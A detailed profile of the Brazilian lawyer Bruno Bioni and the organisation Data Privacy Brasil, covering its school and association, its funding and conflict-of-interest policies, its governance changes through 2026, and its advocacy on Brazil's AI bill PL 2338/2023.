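# Bruno Bioni, Data Privacy Brasil and its work on AI policy

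## From a privacy school to a research and advocacy organisation, 2017–2026

Bruno Bioni is a Brazilian lawyer and academic who specialises in data protection, the law on how companies and governments may collect and use information about people. He co-founded Data Privacy Brasil, which trains professionals, does research and argues for digital rights before Brazil's legislature, courts and regulators. For most of its history, the organisation has consisted of a company that sells privacy courses (the school) and a non-profit for research and advocacy (the association). Its work on artificial intelligence grew out of its work on privacy. Bioni sat on the panel of jurists that wrote the text behind PL 2338/2023, Brazil's main AI bill, and the organisation has pressed Congress for a law that sets duties according to risk and gives rights to people affected by AI systems.

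Bioni holds a master's degree in civil law and a doctorate in commercial law from the University of São Paulo. According to his biography on Data Privacy Brasil's website, he was also a study visitor at the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the European Union's national regulators, and at the Council of Europe's data protection unit, and a visiting researcher at the University of Ottawa. One of his two monographs covers the function and limits of consent as a legitimate basis for using people's data, and the other covers accountability, the duty of those who use data to answer for that use. He teaches at the Brazilian higher education institutions ESPM and IDP-SP and has served on a Superior Electoral Court committee on digital integrity and internet platforms. He also co-chaired a task force on digital transformation in the T20, the group of think tanks that advises the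 G20. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Bruno Bioni* records his votes on statements about how companies manage AI.

### The LGPD and the demand for training

Brazil's general data protection law, the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD), was approved in August 2018 and took effect in September 2020. It covers public bodies as well as private firms, and it gives people rights over data used in decisions about them, such as whether they receive credit or a social benefit. Bioni and his co-director Rafael Zanatta wrote in Data Privacy Brasil's *Relatório Anual 2020* that companies and government departments had to review how they already used personal data and design new products and policies to fit the law. They also needed data protection officers. *Progress on ANPD's enforcement agenda over eight years of LGPD*, an August 2026 note from the law firm TozziniFreire, describes the officer as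 the channel between the organisation, the people whose data it uses and the regulator. These officers needed training, and the two years between the law's approval and its entry into force gave employers a reason to send them on courses early.

The regulator, the ANPD, issues and enforces rules under the LGPD. It began as an "authority" and is now an agency. The Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.881, de 18 de março de 2026* (2026) approved its structure under the new name, and the ANPD (2026) planned to rewrite its internal rules in the second half of that year to suit its new legal status. In a vote on its reorganisation, the ANPD (2026) noted that under a law of September 2025 it is now also the authority for protecting children and adolescents online.

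### The school

In its report on 2022 and 2023, Data Privacy Brasil dates its beginnings to 2017, before Congress approved the LGPD, and the founding of the school to 2018. The most likely explanation is that the work started before the company was set up.

Bioni founded the school with Renato Leite Monteiro, a lawyer who had helped draft the LGPD. The association's 2020 report names both men as founders, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Renato Monteiro* confirms Monteiro's role. Monteiro's doctorate, also from the University of São Paulo, was on the right to an explanation of automated decisions, a subject that came up again in the Senate's debates on AI, where he testified. He later ran the global privacy programme at X, formerly Twitter.

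For its first two years the organisation did little but teach. Its main course, "Privacy and data protection: theory and practice", lasts 58 hours and relies on exercises and case studies. In its report on 2022 and 2023, Data Privacy Brasil said 1,500 people had taken the course. Students in those years included lawyers, data protection officers, public defenders, prosecutors and civil servants from all three levels of government. By 2026 Data Privacy Brasil counted more than 6,000 trained professionals across all its programmes. Both figures are the organisation's own, and they measure attendance, not how people used the training. The school has also run courses for the ANPD, so the organisation has taught staff of the regulator it tries to persuade.

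### The association and the IBGE case

By 2019 the people around the school were doing more than teaching. Mariana Rielli, a lawyer from the human rights sector, joined in March of that year and later led the first research project. Data Privacy Brasil wrote in its annual report for 2021, *Relatório Anual*, that the association was created as an outlet for the whole group's research and advocacy. A non-profit was also well suited to receiving grants, and philanthropic foundations backed its creation in late 2019. It became a formal association, legally separate from the school, in March 2020.

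Zanatta was the association's other first director. He had led the digital rights programme at Idec, a consumer protection institute that acts on behalf of consumers as a group. According to *Rafael Zanatta*, a profile by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), he brought some of Brazil's early collective privacy lawsuits there. That background complemented Bioni's, and Zanatta later published a book on the collective protection of personal data. The IAPP profile lists Monteiro as a third founder of the Data Privacy Brasil association, but the association's own 2020 report lists him only as a founder of the school and a member of the association's advisory council.

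The first project, the Privacy and Data Protection Observatory, opened in January 2020, two months before the paperwork was complete. It produced a documentary on how the LGPD came about and a fortnightly bulletin on regulators, courts and legislation. A second project used more than 132 hours of video to study ten years of debates at the annual privacy seminar of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee. A third project involved both the association and the school. The association signed an agreement with the public defenders' offices of Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo, which hold sensitive data on many poor Brazilians because they give legal aid to people who cannot pay for a lawyer. Its staff interviewed 16 defenders and officials, and the school used those interviews to build case studies for a special class of 70 students. The association then followed the offices' committees as they drew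 up rules for handling data.

In October 2020, when the government nominated the ANPD's first five directors, the association compared the leadership of data protection authorities in 20 countries and pointed out that three of the five Brazilian nominees had ties to the army. By its own count, more than 170 news stories mentioned the study.

Data Privacy Brasil's most consequential early work was in the Supreme Court. In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, the federal government issued Provisional Measure 954 of 2020, an executive act with immediate force of law. It required telephone companies to give their customers' names, numbers and addresses to the IBGE, the national statistics institute, for phone surveys. Opponents challenged the measure as unconstitutional in ADI 6.387, better known as the IBGE case.

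The association joined as *amicus curiae*, an outside party that the court allows to present arguments, and spoke at the hearing. It argued that the protection of personal data is an autonomous fundamental right, independent of the older rights to privacy and secrecy. Names, phone numbers and addresses are not secrets, so a person who could complain only of a breach of intimacy would have had a weak case against their transfer. If data protection is a right of its own, the state must justify the transfer whether or not the data are intimate. The distinction also mattered because the LGPD was not yet in force and the ANPD had no directors.

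The court recognised the right. Data Privacy Brasil reported that the judges had accepted its thesis. The outcome matches what the association asked for, but we can't tell from this how much its speech influenced the court. The association then took part in Senate hearings on a constitutional amendment to add the new right to the Constitution. Now litigating as well as doing research, it entered a second case in early 2021, against a federal register that pools citizens' data across government departments.

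### A seat on the National Data Protection Council

The LGPD also created the National Data Protection Council (CNPD), which advises the ANPD but cannot bind it. According to the CNPD's *Relatório de Atividades 2024-2025* (2025), the council has 23 members from government, the legislature, the justice system, business, unions, universities and civil society. Its main task is to supply material for a national policy on data protection. The association nominated Bioni, who joined in August 2021 in one of the seats for civil society organisations. It described the seat as a collective mandate, to be exercised in dialogue with other groups.

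Bioni's first term on the council was frustrating. In *Nota Pública do conselheiro Bruno Brioni sobre o CNPD 2021-2023*, a public account of his work, Bioni (2023) recalled that three months passed between the appointments and the first meeting. Later the council stopped functioning. In *Recondução ao CNPD 2024-2026*, written after his reappointment, Bioni (2024) partly blamed the internal rules, which allowed only the council's president to call a meeting. He had unsuccessfully proposed letting a simple majority of members call one.

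President Lula appointed the second council on 25 June 2024, eleven months after the ANPD finished its shortlists. Thirty organisations had endorsed Bioni's candidacy, among them Idec, the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (the main Brazilian coalition of digital rights groups), four state public defenders' offices and partners in India, Kenya and Nigeria. In return he published a programme they could judge him by. He wanted public consultations on the national policy, open and broadcast meetings, and the LGPD better reconciled with Brazil's freedom of information law. He thought poor coordination between the two laws had widened the information gap between citizens and the state. He also noted that nearly all the council's members so far had been white, and committed himself and Data Privacy Brasil to supporting a Black candidate in the next round, in 2026.

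This second council delivered more than 800 pages of material for the national policy to the ANPD in June 2025. A year later, Data Privacy Brasil put forward its own proposal, *Proposta Política Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (2026).

Civil society members serve two-year terms, and the CNPD's president had told the council to expect their renewal in 2026. The same council was still sitting on 25 June 2026, exactly two years after the appointments, when it approved its proposals for the regulator's next agenda (CNPD, 2026). Data Privacy Brasil's website still described Bioni as a member after July, which suggests that he stayed on past the end of his term while awaiting the renewal.

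### From two directors to a Members' Council

Bioni and Zanatta ran the association for its first three years, though in 2021 they began to take decisions jointly with two general project coordinators, one of whom was Rielli. Their term ended in the first half of 2023. Rielli joined them on the board in the second half, when Zanatta became president, Bioni vice-president and Rielli deputy director. All three used the title "co-director" in public, which did not reflect that Bioni was formally no longer one of two equal heads. The board managed the association's assets and staff, answered for its accounts and wrote its annual reports.

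In the same year, the school and the association adopted a single "theory of change", a statement of how their activities should lead to the results they want, to run until 2026. They had begun planning it in late 2022 with help from an outside consultancy. They reorganised research and advocacy into three areas (governance and regulation, asymmetries and power, digital platforms and markets), with communications and courses serving all of them. The two had already run joint projects, including the Data Privacy Global Conference, which began in São Paulo in 2022 and drew more than 1,000 participants over its first three editions. Data Privacy Brasil called the conference a landmark in bringing the school and the association together.

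Documents differ on when the company and the non-profit became one organisation. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) wrote that the institutions joined to form a single organisation "as of 2023". Its report on 2022 and 2023 still called them sister organisations in the process of integration, and the current website dates the integration to 2026. These accounts are consistent if the shared plan dates from 2023 and was fully carried out in 2026. Data Privacy Brasil describes the result as two entities "operating under the same mission and vision", which leaves open whether they have legally merged.

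In June 2026, Data Privacy Brasil still listed Bioni, Rielli and Zanatta as its directors. Rielli's time as co-executive director ended in July. Since then Zanatta has been the sole executive director, and Bioni has chaired a four-person Members' Council that includes Rielli. The organisation has published no reason for the change, and there is no public sign of a dispute. A planned handover is plausible, because Rielli had served exactly three years, the same length as the first directors' term, and the 2023 strategy was running out just as the integration took effect.

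Bioni's new post does not include daily management, which is handled by Zanatta and, under him, an operations manager, an institutional manager and the coordinators of each area. The other two council members were not part of the old leadership. Graciela Selaimen managed grants on technology and society at the Ford Foundation, an early funder of the association, from 2013 to 2021, and Rodolfo Avelino is an information security specialist who advises the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee. Data Privacy Brasil does not explain on its website what the council decides, so it is unclear from Bioni's title whether he can overrule the executive director or only advise him. Bioni remains the organisation's best-known representative in public bodies, mainly through his CNPD seat.

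## Who pays for the organisation and how it protects its independence

Foreign foundations pay for most of the association's research and advocacy, and companies pay for a small part. The school earns its own money from courses. In March 2020 the association's directors approved a policy on what outside money it could accept, and they revised it in October 2021. The policy calls for a yearly review, but no later version seems to be public.

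### The funding policy

The revised version of Data Privacy Brasil's *Política de Financiamento Ético e Transparência* (2020) distinguishes the association from the school's company, Data Privacy Ensino Ltda. The association cannot distribute profits to its members or supporters. The policy defines funding as voluntary support, in money or services, for which the association provides nothing in return. Funders may not influence the association's research priorities, decisions or results.

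A group of independent reviewers must approve any grant above R$200,000. In its report on 2021, Data Privacy Brasil explained that the reviewers are paid and work in pairs. If they disagree, the association asks for a third opinion, and the directors must turn the money down if two opinions are negative. Smaller grants must meet the same principles, but no outsider has to check them. The threshold seems to apply to each proposal, so a donor could apparently give R$150,000 twice without triggering a review.

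The association sets extra conditions on money from companies. The contract must state whether a payment is philanthropy or commercial sponsorship. The association also refuses donors with a "systematic" record of illegal or unethical practices, and its advisory council helps it judge their reputations. Data Privacy Brasil's *Ethical Funding and Transparency Policy* (2020) originally excluded companies with any history of such practices. Read strictly, that would have ruled out most large technology companies, because regulators have fined most of them at some point. The word "systematic" was added in 2021 and leaves more to judgement.

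The policy also caps company money at 40% of all funding once the association's annual cash passes R$300,000. In its report on 2022 and 2023, however, Data Privacy Brasil cited a limit of 30% in its statute, the association's founding rules. The statute does not appear to be online, so the exact wording of this limit is unknown. The 30% limit most likely applies now, because a statute normally overrides an internal policy and an association that stays under 30% also complies with a 40% cap. It may not apply if the association changed its statute during the 2026 integration. In the years with published accounts, companies never supplied more than 21% of funding, so the difference had no practical effect. Neither limit applies to foundations, and no rule caps what a single donor can give.

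The association promises to publish its funders' names and sectors, the amounts they give, and a yearly report on its income and spending. Since 2021 the policy has expressly allowed it to give the amounts as totals instead of donor by donor. It can keep confidential details private, and it can choose not to reveal that it rejected an offer, so outsiders can't tell whether or how often the reviewers have turned one down. It does not name the reviewers in the policy or in the governance chapters of its annual reports.

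Staff on a project funded by a company or an NGO cannot personally take money from the same funder while the project lasts. When a staff member's other job created a conflict, the 2020 policy required a written opinion from two people outside the association. Since 2021 an internal committee has assessed these cases first, and the independent reviewers consider a case only if someone disputes the committee's assessment. This is more practical for a team that grew from 20 to 31 people in 2021, but less independent.

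### Budgets and donors

The association's published accounts cover its first four years. "NGOs" here includes philanthropic foundations.

| Period | Budget | International NGOs | National NGOs | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | R$2,925,480 | 62% | 26% | 12% |
| 2021 | R$2,375,000 | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| 2022 | R$2,786,500 | 83.9% (two-year figure) | 9.5% (two-year figure) | 6.6% (two-year figure) |
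| 2023 | R$3,758,800 | as above | as above | as above |

In 2020 the association spent only R$1,246,324, because most of its projects did not get under way until the second half of the year. Spending rose to R$2,035,760 in 2021, and 63% of that went on staff.

Company funding then fell in amount as well as in share. Companies' 21% share in 2021 was about R$499,000, more than the R$433,900 they gave in 2022 and 2023 combined. International organisations more than made up the difference, giving about R$5.5 million over those two years.

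The largest donors in 2022 were the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations, the digital rights group Access Now and Instituto Clima e Sociedade, a Brazilian climate philanthropy. In 2023 Data Privacy Brasil again listed Ford and Instituto Clima e Sociedade, along with Luminate, the New Venture Fund, the National Endowment for Democracy and Google. It did not say how much each gave. If it counted Google as a company, Google gave at most R$433,900 over the two years.

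The Ford Foundation's published grant record, *To expand capacities and engagement of public defenders in personal data*, shows a grant of US$200,000 in April 2020 for the project with public defenders. The named recipient is a company, "Data Privacy Brazil Ltd.", rather than the association, which was then only weeks old. Perhaps the association could not yet receive foreign grants easily. Later in 2020, the association obtained a certificate that it was equivalent to a US non-profit, which makes such grants simpler. Still, the record does not fit neatly with a policy of keeping the company and the association strictly apart.

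Later Ford grants name the association. The Ford Foundation's *General support to expand domestic and international engagement of Brazilian institutions around* records US$353,000 for April 2022 to March 2025, including two increases. *General support and project support for institutional strengthening* records the next grant, US$255,000 approved in May 2025 for the year to March 2026. That is more than twice the earlier yearly average and brings the total for the three grants to US$808,000.

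Data Privacy Brasil does not appear to have published accounts for 2024, 2025 or 2026. It covered 2022 and 2023 in a single report, so it may be planning another for a longer period, although it promises yearly figures in its own policy. Without them, it is unclear what replaced the Ford grant that ended in March 2026, or whether company money has risen again. Some company support did continue, as Ripple, a cryptocurrency and payments company, backed a Data Privacy Brasil booklet on digital identity. Data Privacy Brasil listed this support without giving an amount.

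### Foundations, technology companies and advisers

The association gets 83.9% of its money from abroad and depends on the priorities of a few foundations. A foundation can shape research without interfering in it, by funding some subjects and not others. The ban on donor influence does little to prevent this. General support, which Ford has given since 2022, helps more because the association can decide how to use it. The association also set a goal of diversifying its income, and in May 2025 it hired an adviser with experience in finding new sources, including Brazilian tax-incentive schemes. There is no public sign yet of how far this has worked.

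Graciela Selaimen of the Members' Council worked at Ford when it made the 2020 grant but had left before the two later ones. No source alleges a conflict of interest, and the dates make one less likely.

Technology companies have supported the association from the start. Google and Facebook backed its first project, the privacy observatory, which opened before the funding policy existed. In 2020, according to Data Privacy Brasil, the association studied Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and Google's purchases of Waze and Fitbit, and called Brazil's competition law outdated. In 2021 it helped the consumer institute Idec with its work on the Fitbit deal. It later went to the Senate to defend AI rules that companies opposed. These are good reasons to doubt that company money silenced the association, though it could still have avoided other subjects.

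Google was one of the association's main donors in 2023, the year the AI bill PL 2338/2023 entered the Senate, and an AI law would apply to Google's products. This possible conflict of interest is inferred from the dates, and no source claims that the donation affected the association's position. The accounts do not show who paid for the association's project on AI regulation, so they can't settle the matter.

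Members of the advisory council could also have faced conflicts of interest. The council reviews the association's finances and strategy every six months and gives advice on funding and ethics. In 2020 two of its seven members worked for technology companies: Marília Monteiro at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Renato Leite Monteiro, the school's co-founder, at Twitter. Both were still on the council in 2022 and 2023, by which time Marília Monteiro had moved to the digital bank Nubank. Either could have been asked whether their employer, or a competitor, was a suitable donor. No source reports such a case, and the funding policy does not require advisers to step aside. The main safeguards were that company employees were a minority on the council and that the reviewers, not the council, decided whether to approve large grants.

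By November 2026 both had left. Data Privacy Brasil lists four advisers: Fernanda Bruno, an academic who studies surveillance; Paula Miraglia, an anthropologist; Silvana Bahia, co-director of the technology non-profit Olabi; and Luiz Paulo Pinho, co-founder of the legal technology company Jusbrasil. Pinho and Bahia joined in July 2026. The council still includes someone from the technology business, but no member's biography mentions a current job at a global platform.

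Financial oversight inside the association is harder to assess. In 2020 it was setting up a fiscal council to examine its accounts from 2021, but it did not mention one in the governance chapters of its next two reports. It relied instead on outside finance firms and an external controller, and it allows donors to audit its books.

### Courses, the regulator and the CNPD seat

The association argues for new rules, and the school earns money when employers need people who understand them. An AI law could create demand for courses, as the LGPD did, for example by requiring algorithmic impact assessments, which are documented studies of how a system may affect people's rights. The organisation therefore has a financial incentive to support regulation, though no source accuses it of doing so for this reason. The incentive explains only part of what the association does, since its Supreme Court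 cases and its campaign against officials who use the LGPD to withhold public information are unlikely to create much demand for courses.

The organisation has also taught the regulator. In September 2021 it held a closed workshop on data protection impact reports for staff of the ANPD, the federal digital government office and the Superior Electoral Court. That year the school and the association also ran an open course on data and competition for 40 people, which Data Privacy Brasil said it had organised for members of the ANPD and the competition authority. Experts commonly share knowledge by teaching officials, but teaching also gives them a chance to shape how officials read the law. Data Privacy Brasil also lobbies the ANPD, and it does not say whether the ANPD paid for any of its training, which would have made the regulator a customer.

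The school has also lobbied the ANPD, joining the association in a submission on how companies should report data breaches, a subject that privacy courses are likely to cover.

Bioni's CNPD seat adds a third link to the regulator. In June 2026, CNPD members sent the ANPD seven proposals for its regulatory agenda, with AI among the subjects. A member whose organisation sells training could, in principle, favour topics that companies would then have to study, though this is again an inference. Bioni is also only one member of an advisory council that is meant to include people with interests at stake. The list in CNPD (2025), for example, includes a representative of three trade associations, ABCOMM, ABINC and ABRAPP. Bioni's published programme and his promise to consult other groups make it easier to judge how he uses the seat.

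The organisation's internal safeguard is weaker. Its 2021 conflict-of-interest policy covers employees' outside work, but the organisation does not explain on its website whether the policy also applies to the chair of the Members' Council. Whether it does will matter more if Congress passes the AI bill, because the ANPD would help enforce the law.

### What the 2026 integration changed

The school and the association were never completely separate. The association had its own financial accounts, which appear to exclude course income, since grants and donations make up 100% of the income listed. But the two shared social media accounts and, from 2022, a senior financial analyst. In December 2025, Data Privacy Brasil's *Relatório da primeira edição da EGD* (2025) still presented them as two bodies.

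The integrated organisation's staff includes a "Commercial and Fundraising Advisor", a title that covers both sales and grants. The website still carries the old funding policy, written for a separate association. Data Privacy Brasil has not explained whether course profits can now pay for research or whether grants can cover the school's costs. Funding research from course profits would make it less dependent on foundations but more dependent on the compliance market. Using grants for the school would be harder to justify, because donors would be supporting a business. There is no evidence that either has happened. Accounts listing course income and grants separately would show how the money is used.

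### The Datafication and Democracy Fund

In November 2023 Data Privacy Brasil launched the Datafication and Democracy Fund with the Aapti Institute, from India, and the Paradigm Initiative, which works across Africa. The fund supports non-profits in the Global South that study how the growing use of data affects democracy. Data Privacy Brasil manages the fund and makes the payments. The National Endowment for Democracy, a US foundation that gets most of its money from Congress, supported the fund.

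In the first round, grants ranged from US$2,000 to US$8,000. The three organisations assessed proposals in two stages, and independent experts discussed them in between. Recipients received the money in two instalments and had to report after three and six months. They could not use it for lobbying, such as proposing changes to a bill's wording or telling legislators how to vote. Data Privacy Brasil, which manages the fund, does this kind of work in Congress itself, separately from the fund.

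The committee chose five projects from 60 proposals, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Datafication and Democracy Fund welcomes five organizations from the Global South for*. One was a Brazilian campaign against facial recognition in football stadiums, and another examined the compulsory collection of biometric data from Venezuelan migrants in Colombia. Five maximum grants would total US$40,000.

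The second round, in March 2026, drew more than 80 proposals. Data Privacy Brasil's *Datafication and Democracy Fund awards new round of Global South projects* lists nine recipients, whose projects range from the land and resources used by Malaysian data centres to voting technology in Nigeria. The announcement omits who paid for this round and whether independent experts took part. One recipient, the Argentine group Asociación por los Derechos Civiles, had earlier worked with Data Privacy Brasil on a study of children's data. No source alleges favouritism, and the other two organisations also took part in the selection, but a published rule on applications from past partners would make the choice easier to defend.

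## Drafting and defending the AI bill in the Senate, 2022–2024

In September 2021, before the Senate began its own work on AI, the Chamber of Deputies passed a much thinner bill, PL 21/2020, under an urgency procedure. It listed principles for AI but few enforceable duties, and left most of the detail to self-regulation in each sector. It would also have made people harmed by an AI system prove that its developer or operator was at fault, which is hard when even developers cannot fully explain how a system behaves. Data Privacy Brasil criticised the bill in a technical note. On the organisation's podcast, Bioni said that the deputies had relied on hearings when they could also have held a public consultation, open to people who had not been invited to speak.

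### The Commission of Jurists

After these and other complaints, the president of the Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up the Commission of Jurists in February 2022 to draft one text that would replace PL 21/2020 and two Senate bills on the same subject. The commission had 18 members (Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira, 2023), including Bioni. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the lawyer Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, responsible for the report.

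The Commission worked for 240 days. It heard more than 90 people in public hearings, held a seminar with foreign specialists and invited written contributions from the public. In December 2022 it published a report of more than 900 pages, with a draft law of 45 articles. Pacheco introduced the draft under his own name as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023. Senators could then amend it freely, and the jurists had no vote.

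### How the bill would work

The 2023 text bans AI systems with excessive risk, places heavy duties on those with high risk, and places light duties on the rest. A chapter before the risk rules gives rights to people affected by AI, and some of those rights apply at every level of risk.

Suppose a city buys a system that decides who receives a housing benefit. The bill lists high-risk uses, and article 18 gives criteria for updating the list. These criteria include the potential for material, moral or discriminatory harm and the effect on a vulnerable group. A wrong refusal could leave a poor family without a home, so the system would very probably count as high-risk.

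Before using it, those responsible would have to complete an algorithmic impact assessment. They would record how they had tested for discrimination and what they had done about any they found. The bill allows members of the public to take part in the assessment, and the main conclusions would go into a public database. As a public body, the city would have extra duties, including publishing its preliminary assessments even for low-risk systems.

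Suppose the system marks down applicants who have moved house often. It doesn't use race as a factor, but it turns away more Black applicants than white ones. The bill covers this kind of indirect discrimination as well as direct discrimination, using definitions from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, and an applicant could demand a correction. The city could still treat people differently for a reasonable and legitimate purpose, such as putting the poorest families first. The bill's principles also include effective human supervision and the chance to contest a decision.

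The 2023 text assigned enforcement to a "competent authority". The later version would create the SIA, a national system that joins the ANPD with the regulators of sectors such as banking or health.

### The 2023 comparative study

Data Privacy Brasil published its main research on the bill while the Senate was considering it. *Temas centrais de regulação de IA* (Bioni, Garrote and Guedes, 2023) compared more than 20 laws, bills and guidelines on three themes: risk-based regulation, algorithmic impact assessments and generative AI. The Brazilian texts were five AI bills, the LGPD and a draft law on police use of data. The foreign texts included the European Union's proposed AI Act, bills from Canada, Chile and the United States, China's rules on generative AI, and guidance from the OECD and UNESCO. Most of the foreign texts came from rich countries or international bodies, and Bioni, Garrote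 and Guedes chose them because the Brazilian press covered them most. The study is therefore more useful for comparing the bill with the models senators were hearing about than for learning how countries with problems like Brazil's were regulating AI.

Almost every text used some form of risk-based regulation, but Bioni and colleagues found far less agreement on rights. The two approaches can conflict. A pure risk model is based on how much harm society will tolerate in return for a benefit, and someone harmed by a supposedly low-risk system may have no remedy. Rights set a minimum level of protection that does not depend on that calculation.

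The study proposes several signs that a law has really combined the two, including whether rights come first, in their own chapter, whether some rights apply at every risk level, and how far the law goes in declaring certain uses unacceptable. PL 2338/2023 did well on the first two. Chapter order is weak evidence, though, because a right placed first in a law still does little if nobody enforces it. Rights that apply at every risk level matter more, because a company cannot escape them by arguing that its system belongs in a lower category.

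Nearly all the texts included impact assessments, but they differed widely on how these would work. Bioni and colleagues wanted the assessments to be public, to involve the people affected, and to cover social harms as well as individual ones. The bill partly met the first two conditions but fell short on the third, because it did not expressly include collective rights such as those to work and a healthy environment. The study's examples are badly paid workers who label training data and illegal mining for the minerals in computer chips. Unlike a benefits applicant, a mining community may have no decision about itself to point to, because it may never appear in any system's data.

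The study drew on Brazilian environmental law for its discussion of participation. That law gives civil society groups seats on councils with rule-making powers and lets the public attend hearings on impact studies. The study also warned that companies can capture a regulator, as it said had happened before the 2008 financial crisis.

Generative AI was harder to fit into the scheme because risk depends on how people use a system, and the same model can write a school timetable or a medical report. The study supported two partial answers. A law can require developers to consider reasonably foreseeable risks as well as known ones, as the bill did, and it can specify the duties of each company between the model's developer and its final user.

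The study judged PL 2338/2023 the best of the Brazilian bills but too defensive, because it protected people from bad systems while doing little to help Brazil build better ones. Bioni and colleagues wanted a chapter on the state's duty to provide education and training, like the one in Brazil's 2014 internet law.

Two foundations, Luminate and Heinrich Böll Stiftung, and the campaign group Eko funded the project behind the study. Google, one of the association's main donors that year, was not among the project's named funders.

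### Auditing AI in the classroom

In a second project in 2023, Data Privacy Brasil worked on participation in schools' decisions about AI. Education departments and schools had bought software quickly during the pandemic and kept buying it after classrooms reopened, often without knowing how it affected children. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI in the classroom* proposes an audit in which students, their families and teachers help examine an AI tool that a school may buy.

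The team first reviewed existing models of participation and found that many ignored students' social and regional backgrounds. It then held discussions with students and analysed survey answers from 10- to 15-year-olds on a computer science programme in Santa Maria, in the far south of Brazil. According to the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Research Project Outcomes*, the technology chosen for these students often did not suit their different levels of maturity, so they engaged with it less. Children who sign up for computer science are probably more at ease with technology than most, so the findings may not hold for other classrooms.

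The audit model that came out of this work has roughly four steps:

1. The school brings together students, families, teachers and administrators and asks whether it needs the tool at all, and when and how it would use it.
2. It adapts the discussion to the students' ages. A ten-year-old might describe what feels unfair or uncomfortable about an app, while a fifteen-year-old could discuss what the app does with their data.
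3. The students help to evaluate the tool, and their findings count in the decision to buy it.
4. Once the tool is in use, everyone keeps reporting problems and suggesting changes.

The order of these steps follows from the model's purpose, which is to influence what schools buy before they buy it. The steps are unnumbered on both the project page and in the lab's article.

The researchers also warned of "participatory washing", in which a school consults students for show and then does what it had already planned. The third step is the safeguard against this, but it is the hardest to guarantee because the adults control the budget. The published descriptions do not cover what happens if students reject a tool the school wants.

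The project also contributed to a submission that Data Privacy Brasil made to the UN Human Rights Committee with the research centre InternetLab and the campaign group Privacy International. Data Privacy Brasil (2023) and its partners recommended that public bodies follow formal purchasing procedures when they hire education technology companies, and train officials to judge more than whether a product is easy to use. An audit before purchase depends on formal procedures, because if a school system takes on a product through an informal partnership, there may be no point at which anyone can object.

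The Notre Dame-IBM lab supported the project, one of 15 it selected on AI auditing. IBM, which sells AI systems, has put US$20 million into the lab. The project's funding reached Data Privacy Brasil through a university programme, and there is no sign that it affected the findings.

### Coalizão Direitos na Rede and its technical note

Data Privacy Brasil made its case in Congress partly through Coalizão Direitos na Rede, the digital rights coalition to which it belongs. In 2021 the coalition opposed the rush to pass PL 21/2020, saying Brazil was not ready to regulate AI. In June 2023 it published a letter supporting PL 2338/2023. The change was probably due mostly to the new bill's enforceable duties and rights, which the old one lacked.

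The coalition followed the letter with a detailed technical note in August 2023. Three researchers at LAPIN, a public policy and internet laboratory, wrote it, and two people from the organisation Me Representa reviewed it. Data Privacy Brasil belonged to the coalition that commissioned and backed the note and may have commented on drafts, but it does not appear in the credits.

Azevedo and colleagues welcomed the bill's mix of risk-based and rights-based regulation and proposed changes to its wording. They wanted the protection of children, older people, people with disabilities and other vulnerable groups among the law's foundations, and transparency throughout a system's life. They also asked the law to presume that any individual facing an automated decision is the weaker party. For example, a person refused a loan would not have to show that the bank knew more about the system than they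 did.

On facial recognition, the coalition went further than Data Privacy Brasil did in its own study. The coalition's note cites research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that commercial systems were more accurate for white men than for Black people and women. The note also uses figures in which more than half of Brazilians described themselves as brown or Black. There had already been reports of wrongful arrests. Bioni and colleagues cited the note and the researcher Tarcízio Silva for the view that the law should expressly ban racist, sexist and transphobic systems, with police facial recognition as a leading example, but they presented this as a position some people hold. In their own conclusions, they noted that some countries preferred a ban and others a moratorium, and did not choose between them.

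Data Privacy Brasil's study compared laws and did not list demands, so it is not evidence that the organisation opposed a ban. The organisation also criticised facial recognition in schools in its submission to the UN. Members of the coalition expressed different positions. André Fernandes, a coalition member and the director of IP.rec, a research institute, proposed restrictions on the police that fell short of a ban. In December 2024 he told the news site Brasil de Fato that facial recognition should be limited to cases with a legal basis and a judge's approval.

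### The vote in December 2024

By 2024 Data Privacy Brasil had a campaign project, "IA com Direitos" (AI with Rights). Its slide presentation *IA, Datos Personales y Educación* (2024) describes the forces contesting the bill as unequal. The organisation planned to explain the subject to groups that did not usually work on technology, build a broad civil alliance with them, and make a positive case for regulation. It looked for support in areas such as labour law, child protection, sustainability and violence against women.

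A special Senate committee on AI was due to vote on the bill in July 2024, but its chair postponed the vote. On 28 November the rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, presented a new version. Five days later, Data Privacy Brasil backed that text in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024). The organisation said that Gomes had sought a balance between innovation and fundamental rights and had kept the risk-based approach, but called the text a step back for workers and for the "protection in the face of automation" that the Brazilian Constitution promises them.

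Data Privacy Brasil made a real concession in accepting a text that was weaker for workers. A year earlier, its own study had criticised the bill for neglecting collective rights, including those connected with work. Most of the rest of the note is about changes that industry still wanted, so the organisation probably feared that holding out for stronger protections would help those who wanted to weaken the bill further.

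Fernandes was less satisfied. He said the bill's controls were only partly sufficient, because many uses were no longer classified as high-risk and many obligations had become "good practices". A company could skip a safeguard that had been reduced to a good practice without breaking the law.

### What industry wanted

Brasil de Fato named the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta as opponents of the bill but did not report their reasons. The CNI had sent a lawyer to a September 2024 Senate hearing on self-regulation and good practice, where a Washington trade body for technology companies also spoke. The hearing's subject suggests that the alternative under discussion was to let companies set more of the rules themselves.

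The clearest list of industry's demands comes from one of its opponents, Data Privacy Brasil. In its December note, the organization accused traditional industry and the large platforms of trying to dilute the bill in three ways, but it did not say which companies wanted which changes.

The first demand was to remove the chapter on copyright, which protects creators whose work companies use to train AI. Data Privacy Brasil replied that the chapter defended creators' personal rights. The second was to exempt more of the development and prototype stages from the duty to assess impacts. This is a reasonable position, because a prototype that never leaves the laboratory cannot be used to deny anyone a benefit. But developers choose their data and design early on, when problems are usually easier to fix. Data Privacy Brasil regarded assessment as a basic commitment that should cover those stages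 too. The third demand was to delete a rule on algorithms that recommend content to hold people's attention. The organisation answered that such systems can harm their users.

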